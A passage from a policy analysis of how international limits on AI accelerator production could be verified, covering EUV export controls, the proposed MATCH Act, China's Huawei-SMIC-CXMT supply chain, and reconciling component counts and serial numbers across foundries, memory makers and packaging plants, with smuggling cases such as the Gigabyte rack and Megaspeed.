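A shortage of EUV capacity would hurt makers of cheaper chips most. At $20,000 per wafer and a 70% yield, the two large processor dies in an accelerator cost about $900. A 100-square-millimetre phone processor costs about $33 at a 95% yield. If scarcity doubled the wafer price, the added cost would be about 2% of the price of a $40,000 accelerator and 4% of the price of an $800 phone.

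Accelerator designers could afford to pay much more than double. One wafer carries enough working dies for about 22 accelerators, worth nearly $900,000 at that price, although HBM and packaging are also expensive. Phone makers couldn't match such bids and would have to raise prices, make fewer phones or keep using older processors.

Suppose accelerators use 36% of leading-edge wafers and governments want to halve accelerator production by cutting EUV capacity. If the cut fell equally on all products, governments would have to remove half the capacity. But if accelerator designers outbid everyone else, governments would have to remove 82%, and no leading-edge wafers would remain for phones, PCs or ordinary servers. The required cut would be somewhere in between, since foundries have long-term contracts and want to keep their other customers. Limiting accelerator wafers at the foundry would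 avoid this harm to other products.

### Denying machines to a country

The Dutch government has blocked EUV sales to China since 2019, after the first Trump administration persuaded it to. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The United States has added its own controls. According to McGuire, it restricts sales of advanced machines and their specialised components anywhere in China, bans sending any American tools to advanced Chinese factories, and limits Americans' servicing of equipment there. Most Chinese makers of chip equipment also can't buy American components. The United States could extend its rules to ASML's machines because ASML's Californian subsidiary, Cymer, makes light sources for them. Current rules, however, exempt key allies.

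Dutch controls are narrower. The Netherlands began restricting some advanced DUV machines in 2023 and expanded the controls in September 2024. Chinese companies used the time to stockpile machines. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that they probably bought about 90 of the 129 advanced "immersion" DUV machines that ASML shipped in 2024. In November 2025, McGuire testified that allied companies still had staff at advanced Chinese factories, including SMIC's and Huawei's.

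IAPS attributes much of China's weakness in AI chips to equipment controls, and expects China's domestic production in 2026 to be 1–2% of the amount made by American companies. China can still make some accelerators with DUV machines, and it is trying to develop its own EUV machines.

However, denying China EUV machines hasn't reduced the world's total capacity. ASML has more orders than it can fill, so a machine it can't sell to China can go to TSMC, Samsung or another customer. To cap total capacity, governments would also have to limit sales to everyone else.

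### The proposed MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would tighten the controls on DUV machines and on servicing. It would ban the sale or servicing of "chokepoint" equipment, such as immersion DUV machines, in China and other countries of concern, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. It would also cut off all facilities run by five Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei and SMIC, from foreign equipment and technical support.

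The Senate bill would give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they didn't, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American rules to their equipment. In the House, Baumgartner (2026) offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would allow 240 days, with one possible extension of up to 60, and would expire after five years. Its countrywide controls would exempt existing foreign-owned plants in China.

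The Dutch foreign ministry called such extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". The bill could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that further limits would make Chinese competitors develop their own machines faster. That is a real drawback of denial, but ASML has a commercial interest in making this argument, and the existing controls already give China a strong reason to replace foreign machines.

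The bill had not become law by early December 2026. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that it was set to become part of the Senate's defence bill. Senator Ruben Gallego has since said that it is too broad and may have to wait until 2027, according to *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026). The Dutch trade minister planned to visit Washington to argue against it.

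China already can't buy EUV machines, so the MATCH Act matters for EUV mainly as a test of servicing controls. If ASML stopped servicing China's DUV machines, governments would learn how quickly factories lose output without servicing. The dispute over the Act also shows how much any EUV limit depends on the Netherlands. To support a worldwide quota, the Dutch government would have to restrict one of the country's largest companies in every market.

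### EUV on the five tests

EUV lithography is the least AI-specific of the five stages, because its machines make memory and ordinary processors as well as accelerators. Inspectors would need to monitor one supplier and visit fewer than 20 production sites. They could count the machines almost exactly, but they would need the foundries' records to estimate how many accelerators those machines make.

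EUV machines have only one supplier, which makes this the hardest stage to replace in the short term. Older machines can do some of the same work, but at a higher cost and with lower yields. Limits on EUV machines are therefore well suited to denying a country the most efficient way to make advanced chips. They could also cap the growth of all leading-edge production over several years, but they can't be used to count accelerators or hold their output to a particular annual number.

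## Covering China's separate chip supply chain

An agreement that covered only TSMC, the three established HBM makers and ASML would miss most of the accelerators that China makes for itself. Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, now relies mainly on SMIC, a Chinese foundry that has no EUV machines. About half of Huawei's 2026 accelerators probably contain no HBM, and Chinese companies can do the packaging.

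Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce only 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. But Huawei's output would matter more if the rest of the world capped its own. With a cap of 5 million H100-equivalents a year, Huawei would add another 18%.

### Following an Ascend through China

Huawei's current accelerator, the Ascend 950, has two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres each, which SMIC makes on its N+3 process. The previous model, the 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and many of the dies used in 910Cs came from the batch that TSMC unknowingly made for Huawei. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies because a larger share of them would work when made by SMIC. The 950's TPP is about 8,000, half that of the H100 but well above the main American threshold of 4,800.

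The 950 comes in two versions with different memory. The 950PR probably uses memory related to the low-power kind in phones, which CXMT, China's largest memory maker, can supply in volume. The 950DT uses HBM that Huawei sells under its own brand without naming the maker (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*).

The dies and memory then go to a packaging plant. Huawei doesn't disclose which company packages each model, but JCET, Tongfu and Huatian are three large Chinese candidates with decades of experience in outsourced work. JCET showed a packaging method for HBM3E at a trade fair in 2026, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*.

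Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production starts from the memory available for each model. The last column follows from its figures for each chip's speed:

| Model | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Not HBM, probably from CXMT | 375,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 345,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 120,000 |
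| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM | 40,000 |

Accelerators with foreign HBM therefore provide about 44% of Huawei's computing power but make up only a third of its units. Samsung's and SK hynix's sales records could at best help inspectors trace those units. The other million accelerators would barely appear in the accounts of any company outside China.

### Printing advanced chips without EUV

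The finest pattern a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends mainly on the wavelength of its light:

narrowest line ≈ k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens or mirrors collect, and *k* depends on the process. With *k* at 0.3, an EUV machine with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33 can print lines as narrow as about 12 nanometres. The best DUV machines use 193-nanometre light and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. With the same *k*, they can print lines no narrower than about 43 nanometres, roughly twice the width of the finest wires on a 7-nanometre chip.

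A foundry can get below that limit by patterning the same layer more than once. One way is to split the layer between two masks. The foundry prints every second line, etches those lines into the wafer, and then prints the missing lines in the gaps. Another way is to print widely spaced lines, coat their sides with a thin film and remove the original lines. This leaves two narrow strips of film for every line printed, and repeating the process leaves four.

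Each extra cycle takes time on several kinds of machine and adds opportunities for defects. Separate exposures must also line up to within a few nanometres, or wires will touch or miss their connections. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese factories need 1.5 to 2 times as many hours of lithography per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. SMIC has nevertheless sold 7-nanometre chips since 2022. Its N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, roughly four-fifths as many as TSMC's 5-nanometre family, by Epoch AI's figures.

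### What the method costs

The American Enterprise Institute says SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. Both figures come from one March 2025 TechPowerUp news item about a process SMIC had not yet finished. SMIC doesn't publish its costs or yields, so other evidence can only test these figures indirectly.

A yield of 20% is believable for large dies. Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work. At the same defect density, about 35% of the Ascend 950's dies would work, and 18% of dies as large as the 910C's. SemiAnalysis also described SMIC's 7-nanometre yields as poor in September 2025. But yield depends on die size, so 20% may be too low for the 950, which has smaller dies than the 910C.

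SMIC's 40–50% cost premium more likely refers to wafers than to working dies. If an SMIC wafer costs 40–50% more than a TSMC wafer and only 20% of its dies work, compared with 70% at TSMC, each working die costs about five times as much. The premium can't describe working dies unless the two companies' yields are much closer than that.

Even the high figure wouldn't stop Huawei. A wafer fits about 143 of the 950's dies, so a 20% yield leaves 29 working ones. At $20,000 per wafer, each working die would cost about $700, and two would cost $1,400. Epoch AI thinks a 950DT might sell for $20,000. A buyer that can't get Nvidia's products, or a government that wants its own supply, would readily pay that.

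Low yield matters more because it uses up factory capacity. Huawei's 2026 production of the 950 would require 2.1 million working dies, or about 2.7 million if a fifth of the packages fail. At yields of 20–35%, SMIC would have to process roughly 55,000 to 95,000 wafers.

SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers seem to have enough lithography machines to make the Ascend 950. The American Enterprise Institute calculates that each of the roughly 90 immersion machines they bought in 2024 could make at most 2.4 million passes over wafers per year. At half that speed and 100 passes per wafer, the machines could process about 1.1 million wafers a year. The institute itself estimates several million. Both figures are far above what the 950 needs, although the machines also make other products and a factory needs many other tools. SemiAnalysis found in 2025 that SMIC gave little of its capacity to Ascend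 dies because phone processors were better business, and warned that this could change quickly.

### Memory is the tightest limit

DigiTimes reported in October 2025 that CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026 and finish developing the faster HBM3E in 2027. CXMT has since moved to HBM3E sooner, but with low yields. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), CXMT decided in October to begin production with as little as 20% of its chips usable. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) puts the usable share at 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK hynix.

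By matching SK hynix's yield, CXMT could almost triple its HBM supply without building new capacity. If CXMT put 10,000 wafers into 8-layer HBM stacks, with room for 65 stacks on each wafer before losses, a 25% yield would give it about 160,000 working stacks. Each 950DT uses four stacks, so that would be enough for 40,000 of them. At SK hynix's yield, the same wafers would supply 114,000.

In late November, Downing reported that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet, so Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM in 2026 looks optimistic. Leaving them out would reduce Huawei's estimated total computing power by about 14%. Huawei doesn't seem to expect a quick solution either. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that Huawei has told customers its next flagship will run largely on Samsung and SK hynix memory because Chinese makers can't supply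 enough.

Epoch AI has also modelled what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It compares Huawei with Nvidia by multiplying two gaps:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte

Multiplying the two gaps for 2026 (73 × 2.7) shows Nvidia making almost 200 times as much as Huawei. By 2028, CXMT's expansion narrows the first gap to 11, but Nvidia's better processors widen the second to 9, so Nvidia would still make about 100 times as much as Huawei. Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents that year. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, with 18 times as many Chinese wafers going to HBM as at the end of 2026, Huawei could make 12–18 million, more than half of what Nvidia is making in 2026.

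Three other Chinese designers, Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon, shipped about 390,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026. If they keep up that pace and their chips match Huawei's average, China's total output for the year would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. This estimate is rough because the three companies' chips vary widely and some may contain foreign parts.

### Chinese EUV machines

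Chinese EUV machines would let SMIC make denser chips with fewer steps. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but hadn't yet printed a working chip. Even a prototype that could print working chips would be a long way from a fleet of machines that can run day and night. Epoch AI doesn't expect China's EUV efforts to succeed until after 2030, and expects SMIC to stay at the equivalent of 5 nanometres until at least then.

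Huawei is trying to fit more transistors into the same area by stacking one processor die on another. It has started with phone chips and plans to extend the method to its Ascend AI chips in 2030. Both dies in a stack must work. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, that would be true of about half of the stacks made from phone dies, but only about 1% of those made from 800-square-millimetre dies.

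### Horinger as a measure of scale

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia uses accelerators from this supply chain. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site's Ascend 910B and 910C accelerators provide 81,000 H100-equivalents, up from 19,000 in early 2026, and that its computing equipment can draw 170 megawatts. Epoch AI projects 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

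According to Ben Cottier's November 2026 study of the site, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Nvidia ships Rubin GPUs with as much total computing power as Horinger in about four days. Horinger is still far too large to leave out of an agreement, because it has about 5,000 times the computing power of the 16-H100 clusters that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would monitor.

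### If China joins

If China joined an agreement, its factories would need the same registers, seals and reject checks as TSMC's. These are the main places to start:

| Stage | Companies | Known sites |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | SMIC; plants linked to Huawei | Shanghai; Shenzhen |
| Memory | CXMT; XMC | Hefei and Beijing, with expansion in Shanghai; Wuhan |
| Packaging | JCET; Tongfu; Huatian | Several cities, with headquarters in Jiangyin, Nantong and Tianshui |

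The list is certainly incomplete, and it could go out of date quickly. Notebookcheck reports that CXMT has been building cleanrooms in 12 months, about half the usual time. China would have to declare every plant with immersion lithography or memory-stacking equipment, and inspectors would need the right to visit other plants on suspicion.

Some checks would need adjusting. SMIC may expose a layer several times, so inspectors who estimate output from exposure logs would have to choose a layer that needs only one exposure. They also couldn't rely on HBM to recognise an accelerator, because the 950PR has none. Huawei's own HBM may also look unfamiliar. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huawei plans to present a design with 4,096 data lines, twice as many as standard HBM4.

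Low yields make cheating easier. If SMIC reported a yield of 20% when the true figure was 25%, it could hide one working die for every four it declared. A foundry with a true yield of 70% that underreported by the same five points could hide only one for every 13. Only about 6% of SMIC's supposed rejects would work, so inspectors would have to retest about 50 rejects to have a 95% chance of finding a working die.

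China would have good reason to fear such inspections, because a visitor to SMIC could learn which foreign machines it uses and who services them, which American officials want to know for export controls. Members could agree that inspectors would report only quantities of dies, stacks and packages, and that no government could use inspection data to enforce trade restrictions. TSMC and SK hynix would want the same protection to keep Chinese inspectors from learning their methods.

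Access could begin in matched pairs, with TSMC's plant in Phoenix opening to inspectors on the same day as SMIC's in Shanghai. The 1987 missile treaty set a precedent by having American inspectors monitor a plant at Votkinsk in Russia while Soviet inspectors monitored one in Utah. But most of the plants that China would want to inspect are in Taiwan, whose government Beijing doesn't recognise. Although Taiwan isn't a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the agency has inspected its nuclear sites for decades under an arrangement that includes the United States. A chip inspectorate could use a similar arrangement.

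### If China stays out

Without China's cooperation, other governments could withhold HBM, machines, parts and servicing, and try to estimate what China still makes. But the export controls don't cover most of the tools for stacking dies, including the machines that align and bond them. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in early 2025 to 45% by the end of the year, according to Epoch AI.

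Satellite images are good for finding large data centres. At Horinger, Epoch AI estimates each building's electrical power from its cooling equipment. It uses moving fans, water vapour and parked cars to judge whether the building is running, which avoids counting empty shells. One building was structurally complete except for some cooling towers in February 2025 but wasn't fully operating until May 2026. But to estimate computing power from electrical power, Epoch AI has to assume which chips are inside and how full the racks are.

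Images of a factory show even less about what it makes. SMIC can make phone processors and Ascend dies in the same building, and CXMT can switch wafers between ordinary memory and HBM. Outsiders disagree even about CXMT's total capacity. Notebookcheck puts it at roughly 200,000 wafers a month, while DigiTimes expected 280,000 by the end of 2025. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output also differed by a factor of four. Governments could use such estimates to judge whether China was far behind or catching up, but not to verify a limit.

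### Does denial speed up substitution?

Critics argue that export controls force China to build its own chip industry, which destroys the leverage the controls depend on. There is plenty of evidence that this substitution is happening. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only overseas and is pushing domestic suppliers to meet up to 80% of demand. Bernstein expects Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to fall to about 8%, from 66% in 2024. Tom's Hardware also reports that Chinese toolmakers, including Naura, are designing machines for HBM assembly. CXMT would probably not start production with 20% yields if its customers could freely buy from SK hynix.

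Huawei's software could also improve. Epoch AI notes that export controls push more work onto Ascend chips, which exposes faults in the software and gives Huawei a chance to fix them.

China is replacing foreign products with much worse ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that the best American accelerators were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's newest chip is slower than the earlier 910C, as that analysis predicted from Huawei's own plans. Huawei's software is also still weak. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

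Both sides are probably partly right, because the controls have increased demand for Chinese chips but reduced the supply of good ones. It is hard to tell how much the controls have sped up substitution, since China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022. The reply is convincing if the aim is to slow China over the next few years.

Replacing foreign parts with Chinese ones makes a later agreement harder to verify, which performance comparisons don't show. Analysts could use Samsung's 2024 memory sales to estimate how many Ascend chips Huawei could build. Once CXMT supplies all of Huawei's memory, the sales data for such estimates will exist only in China.

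## Cross-checking counts between stages

Foundries, memory makers, packaging plants and designers would each send inspectors their own figures, any of which could be false. Inspectors can check the figures against one another because several companies record the same parts. When SK hynix ships a memory stack, a packaging plant should record its arrival a few days later and put it into an accelerator some weeks after that. This comparison, which accountants call reconciliation, is meant to find parts or chips that the companies haven't accounted for in their reports.

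Nuclear inspectors call a gap in one plant's accounts "material unaccounted for" and a disagreement between two plants a "shipper/receiver difference". They have to weigh and sample uranium powder and plutonium solution, with some error each time. Accelerators are easier to account for because inspectors can count memory stacks and finished packages one by one.

### Balancing the books

The balances for foundries and packaging plants follow one general rule, which should hold at every site for each product and each period:

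opening stock + receipts = shipments + scrap + closing stock

Parts leave a packaging plant inside finished accelerators, so inspectors use the parts list to convert the number of accelerators shipped into the number of parts. For example, a shipment of 10,000 B300s accounts for 20,000 dies and 80,000 memory stacks. Closing stock includes loose parts and the parts in unfinished packages.

The books of neighbouring companies should also agree:

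sender's shipments = receiver's receipts + increase in goods in transit

| From | To | What should match | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Packaging plant | Working processor dies, by product code and container seal | Days |
| Memory maker | Packaging plant or designer's warehouse | HBM stacks, by serial number | Days |
| Packaging plant or test company | Designer or contract manufacturer | Packages that passed final test, by serial number | Days |
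| Contract manufacturer | Data centre | Accelerators, by package and rack number | Days to weeks |

Companies would need to use the same cut-off time, product codes and units. They would also need a rule for goods that one company owns and another holds. Nvidia buys HBM that a packaging plant then stores, so both companies might report the same stacks, or neither might. The simplest rule is that whoever has the goods on site reports them and names the owner.

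Each company should file its report directly with the inspectorate, without seeing its suppliers' or customers' figures. Otherwise a dishonest plant could wait for the foundry's report and copy the number it needed.

Where parts have serial numbers, inspectors should compare lists of those numbers as well as totals. If a plant fails to record 500 arriving stacks and enters another 500 twice, its total will be right, but comparing the lists will reveal 500 missing numbers and 500 duplicates. Inspectors can also use the missing numbers to identify which shipments to look for.

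### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. In one quarter, a packaging plant reports that it finished 1 million accelerators of one model, each with two processor dies and eight HBM stacks. It lost 2% of packages during production. The number of stacks it used should be:

1,000,000 × 8 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 8.16 million

The memory makers report delivering 8.6 million stacks for this model. That leaves about 0.44 million unexplained, enough for roughly 54,000 more accelerators at the same loss rate. For comparison, Nvidia shipped that many Rubin GPUs about every three weeks in late 2026.

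The calculation so far ignores changes in stock, so the gap isn't yet evidence of cheating. Inspectors would have to work through the possible explanations:

| Explanation | Innocent or guilty | Record that would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The designer or plant added to its stock | Innocent, if declared | Warehouse inventory, with a sample of serial numbers read on site |
| The stacks are in unfinished packages | Innocent | The plant's production log |
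| The stacks are in transit | Innocent | Carrier's documents and seal numbers, then receipts the next month |
| The plant lost 7% of packages instead of 2% | Innocent | About 75,000 rejected packages, instead of 20,000 |
| The stacks went into another model | Innocent, if registered | The other model's parts list and output |
| The plant made accelerators it didn't report | Guilty | The foundry's die deliveries and the plant's log of interposer wafers |
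| Someone sent the stacks to an undeclared plant | Guilty | Delivery addresses and missing receipts |
| Someone is hoarding the stacks for later use | Guilty | Payments for storage and the memory makers' delivery lists |

Processor dies provide the most useful second check. The plant would need about 109,000 of them to make 54,000 hidden accelerators. If the foundry delivered that many more dies than the plant's report accounts for, hidden production is the most likely explanation. If the die counts match, the stacks are probably in storage or in another model. Hidden production would also have used about 3,400 extra interposer wafers, at 16 packages per wafer.

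If the designer shows that its warehouse inventory rose by 300,000 stacks, and inspectors confirm this by sampling, about 137,000 stacks remain unexplained, enough for some 17,000 accelerators. Inspectors could take the memory makers' list of delivered serial numbers and cross off every stack in a finished package, a reject or the declared inventory. The remaining entries would give the serial number and delivery address of each missing stack.

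An unexplained gap is ambiguous, and an inspectorate should plan its response in advance. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest a series of escalating steps. The inspectorate could ask for clarification, investigate a particular site, or demand more intrusive checks there. If these failed, it could demand that the party temporarily stop using some of its computing clusters, or impose partial penalties. For a production agreement, a natural equivalent would be to pause deliveries of HBM to the plant until the company accounted for the missing stacks.

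### Time lags

Packaging, assembly and final test take about eight weeks, so the stacks delivered in a given month mostly go into accelerators finished two months later. When production is growing, comparing deliveries with output from the same month creates a false surplus. If output grows by 5% a month, deliveries run about 10% ahead of the stacks in finished packages. In the example, that would be more than 0.8 million stacks, almost twice the gap that inspectors were trying to explain.

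Inspectors can count the unfinished packages at the start and end of each period, so they don't need the fixed delay that Epoch AI has to assume. The balance then holds however fast production is growing.

Goods in transit need an arrival deadline, because otherwise a company could list diverted parts as "in transit" indefinitely. If a container normally arrives within five days, inspectors might allow ten before they ask about it.

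### How large a gap to tolerate

Yield is another source of error. If inspectors in the example knew only that the packaging loss was between 1.5% and 2.5%, their estimate of the stacks used could be off by about 42,000 in either direction, enough for 5,000 accelerators. They can avoid this error by counting the rejects.

Some differences will remain because workers misread labels, enter shipments late or break parts. The inspectorate therefore needs a tolerance limit, above which it investigates. Suppose honest errors at one plant are random, with a standard deviation of 10,000 stacks a month. If the limit is three standard deviations, or 30,000 stacks, chance alone will produce a surplus above it about once in 740 months. An inspectorate with 100 such accounts would face one false alarm of this kind about every seven months, which seems manageable.

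A careful cheater would stay below the limit. At this plant, they could take 10,000 stacks a month, enough for about 1,200 accelerators, and the monthly test would have only about a one-in-four chance of raising an alarm within a year.

Adding up the monthly gaps makes the theft easier to detect, because random errors partly cancel while stolen stacks accumulate. After 12 months, the standard deviation of the total error would be about 35,000 stacks, and the cheater would have taken 120,000. A three-standard-deviation test on the yearly total would detect this about two times in three. Stock-counting errors cancel more reliably than other random errors, because each month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock.

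But by then the cheater could have built almost 15,000 accelerators. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much computing power the agreement's members consider dangerous. Baker and colleagues want to verify large-scale AI work, which they define as using thousands of high-end chips for several months. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume as a precaution that developers will be able to spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, inspectors would have to cover small data centres too. The draft treaty sets a still stricter limit of 16 H100s, which together have less computing power than two Rubin GPUs.

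Comparing totals would never reveal two missing accelerators in a million. Matching serial numbers could reveal them, but only if they had been listed in the first place.

### Lies that the comparison catches

Cross-checking works best when one company lies but its suppliers and customers report honestly. If a packaging plant leaves accelerators out of its report, the foundry and memory makers will have reported shipping more parts than the plant's reported accelerators would use. If the plant claims it scrapped the extra parts, inspectors can check by examining the rejects.

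If a memory maker under-reports its shipments, an honest packaging plant will report more arrivals than the memory maker reports shipping. TSMC's sales of base dies to SK hynix would provide a further check on SK hynix's count. If a designer under-reports the accelerators it received, its report will contradict the test company's count.

When two companies' counts disagree, inspectors would need a third record, such as a customs declaration, the carrier's receipt or the payment, to tell which one is wrong. They could also compare the counts for different parts. If the counts of dies, HBM and interposers all imply the same number of missing accelerators, the error most likely came from the packaging plant. If only the HBM counts disagree, inspectors should start with the memory maker and the warehouses.

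Companies in several countries help make most current accelerators, which makes it harder to coordinate false counts. To hide a batch of Rubin GPUs, Nvidia would need help from a Taiwanese foundry, at least one Korean or American memory maker, a packaging plant and a test company. Several governments could investigate these companies.

### Lies that it misses

Companies that agree on the same false figures can defeat the comparison. If a foundry, a memory maker and a packaging plant all leave out the parts for 10,000 accelerators, their counts will still match. Inspectors would then have to rely on other evidence, such as the exposure logs on lithography machines or the foundry's purchases of blank wafers.

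They could also interview employees, as Scher and Thiergart propose. A person with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at a chipmaker would normally know about a change to a chip's masks, which requires several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail. But a government could restrict a violation to a small, carefully watched group. Baker and colleagues also warn that automation could reduce the number of people who know what is going on.

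Employees can also deceive their employers. Taiwanese prosecutors have charged nine people, including Nvidia and Super Micro staff, over alleged illegal exports of B300 AI servers to China, according to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*. The prosecutors say in a document that company staff must check the customer on site for any purchase of more than eight high-end servers. The charges are unproven, but if staff who carry out such checks took part in a scheme, the seller's and buyer's papers could agree perfectly.

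The comparison is also weaker when one company owns several stages. Samsung runs a foundry, makes HBM and packages chips, so it could record every transfer of parts for a complete accelerator in a single set of books. TSMC makes processor dies and interposers and then packages them. An inspectorate could require each plant to report separately and could itself seal containers that move between them. This would restore some independence, though the same managers would still control both reports. Chinese chipmakers are nominally separate companies, but their government could direct several of them at once.

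Finally, accelerators can go missing after the last count even if all the factory accounts are correct. A packaging plant reports a finished accelerator, the designer reports selling it, and a server maker reports shipping it. If nobody checks that it arrived and stayed at its destination, the buyer can move it elsewhere undetected.

### Following chips to the data centre

Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors verify each chip's chain of custody, meaning the record of who has held it and where. Inspectors would check the locations and owners of random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction. They could visit sites, use video cameras and give each chip a hard-to-fake identifier. Buyers of small quantities might be exempt.

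Inspectors need larger samples to detect smaller shortfalls. A sample of 300 chips gives a 95% chance of detecting that 1% are missing, but inspectors would need about 3,000 if only 0.1% were missing. They could read many of the serial numbers during a single visit to a large data centre.

Sampling from the register can't find an accelerator that was never entered in it. Baker and colleagues say that declaring individual chips isn't strictly necessary but would make verification easier. To show that the register is complete, inspectors would need to reconcile the counts of dies, HBM and packages at the factories. This reconciliation covers chips until they are registered, and custody checks cover them afterwards.

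Baker and colleagues classify financial audits and information from data centre suppliers as supplementary evidence, because a determined party could forge or evade it. That is reasonable for documents on their own, but accounts are much harder to forge when several other companies hold matching entries and inspectors can compare those entries with physical stock.

Harack and colleagues concentrate on what accelerators do after installation. Their main scheme would put special verification hardware in data centres and create a shared data centre, trusted by all sides, to analyse the results confidentially. They think serious effort could make rules on data centre computing verifiable within a few years. Like Baker and colleagues, they recommend combining imperfect methods so that each covers another's weaknesses. Hardware in declared data centres can't monitor a chip taken elsewhere, so this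 approach also depends on knowing where the chips are.

### The Gigabyte rack

Serial numbers can be used to identify chips after a sale. On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a data centre in Shanghai had installed a system made by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte with 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which the United States restricts from sale to China. Bloomberg identified the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents.

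Three days later, Gigabyte said it had traced the serial numbers to late-2025 shipments to a Malaysian customer, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Gigabyte didn't name the customer and said it didn't know how the equipment had reached Shanghai. The news agency AFP gave a more cautious account in Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026), reporting that Gigabyte was still investigating whether the reported rack was the one it had shipped.

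The match is good evidence that the numbers in the Chinese documents belong to equipment that Gigabyte sold to Malaysia, but weaker evidence that the rack is in Shanghai. According to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026), the documents list the rack as security for a $14 million loan. Someone could list a rack located elsewhere, or copy the numbers from one they had never owned. An inspector could settle this by visiting the data centre and verifying the chips' identity with their built-in cryptographic keys. Even then, the serial numbers wouldn't show who had moved the rack or whether the Malaysian customer knew.

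The trace also came roughly a year after the sale, and only because journalists had obtained the Chinese documents. Gigabyte had required customers to promise in writing not to divert servers, but as TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) points out, a seller can't tell from such a promise where a rack goes after it ships. Gigabyte believed it had sent the same customer further small shipments after the one that was traced.

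Regular reconciliation could have raised the question much earlier. The Malaysian customer would have had to confirm the rack's arrival and include its serial numbers in every later stock report. Inspectors would have noticed at the next report if the customer had stopped listing them, but if it had kept listing them after the rack was gone, the false entries would have gone undetected until an inspector asked to see the rack.

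American rules now require more records from sellers. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster. Sales to qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt, but the exporter has to report them. Gigabyte said it had shipped its racks under an export licence, which may have been Taiwanese, since the American requirement for Malaysia is recent. Either licence would record where the racks were supposed to go, but only a later check can show that they are still there.

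### Two counts of Megaspeed's chips

Two counts of Nvidia GPUs disagree for Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that buys Nvidia hardware for data centres. EconoTimes reports that customs data show Megaspeed imported more than 136,000 GPUs from 2023 to late 2025, while Nvidia's own records list about 86,000. The gap matches a Bloomberg finding, relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, that Nvidia gave US officials a count of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners that was 50,000 too low.

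More than a third of the imports are therefore missing from Nvidia's records, but this doesn't show that anyone smuggled them. Nvidia often sells to server makers, so it may not learn who buys the finished servers. Customs data could also count the same GPUs twice if one Megaspeed subsidiary shipped them to another. Confusion between dies and packages is less likely, because the declared value of $4.6 billion is about $34,000 per GPU, a plausible price for a complete accelerator. The best way to resolve the difference would be to collect the serial number of every GPU that the server makers sold to Megaspeed, remove duplicates and look for the hardware.

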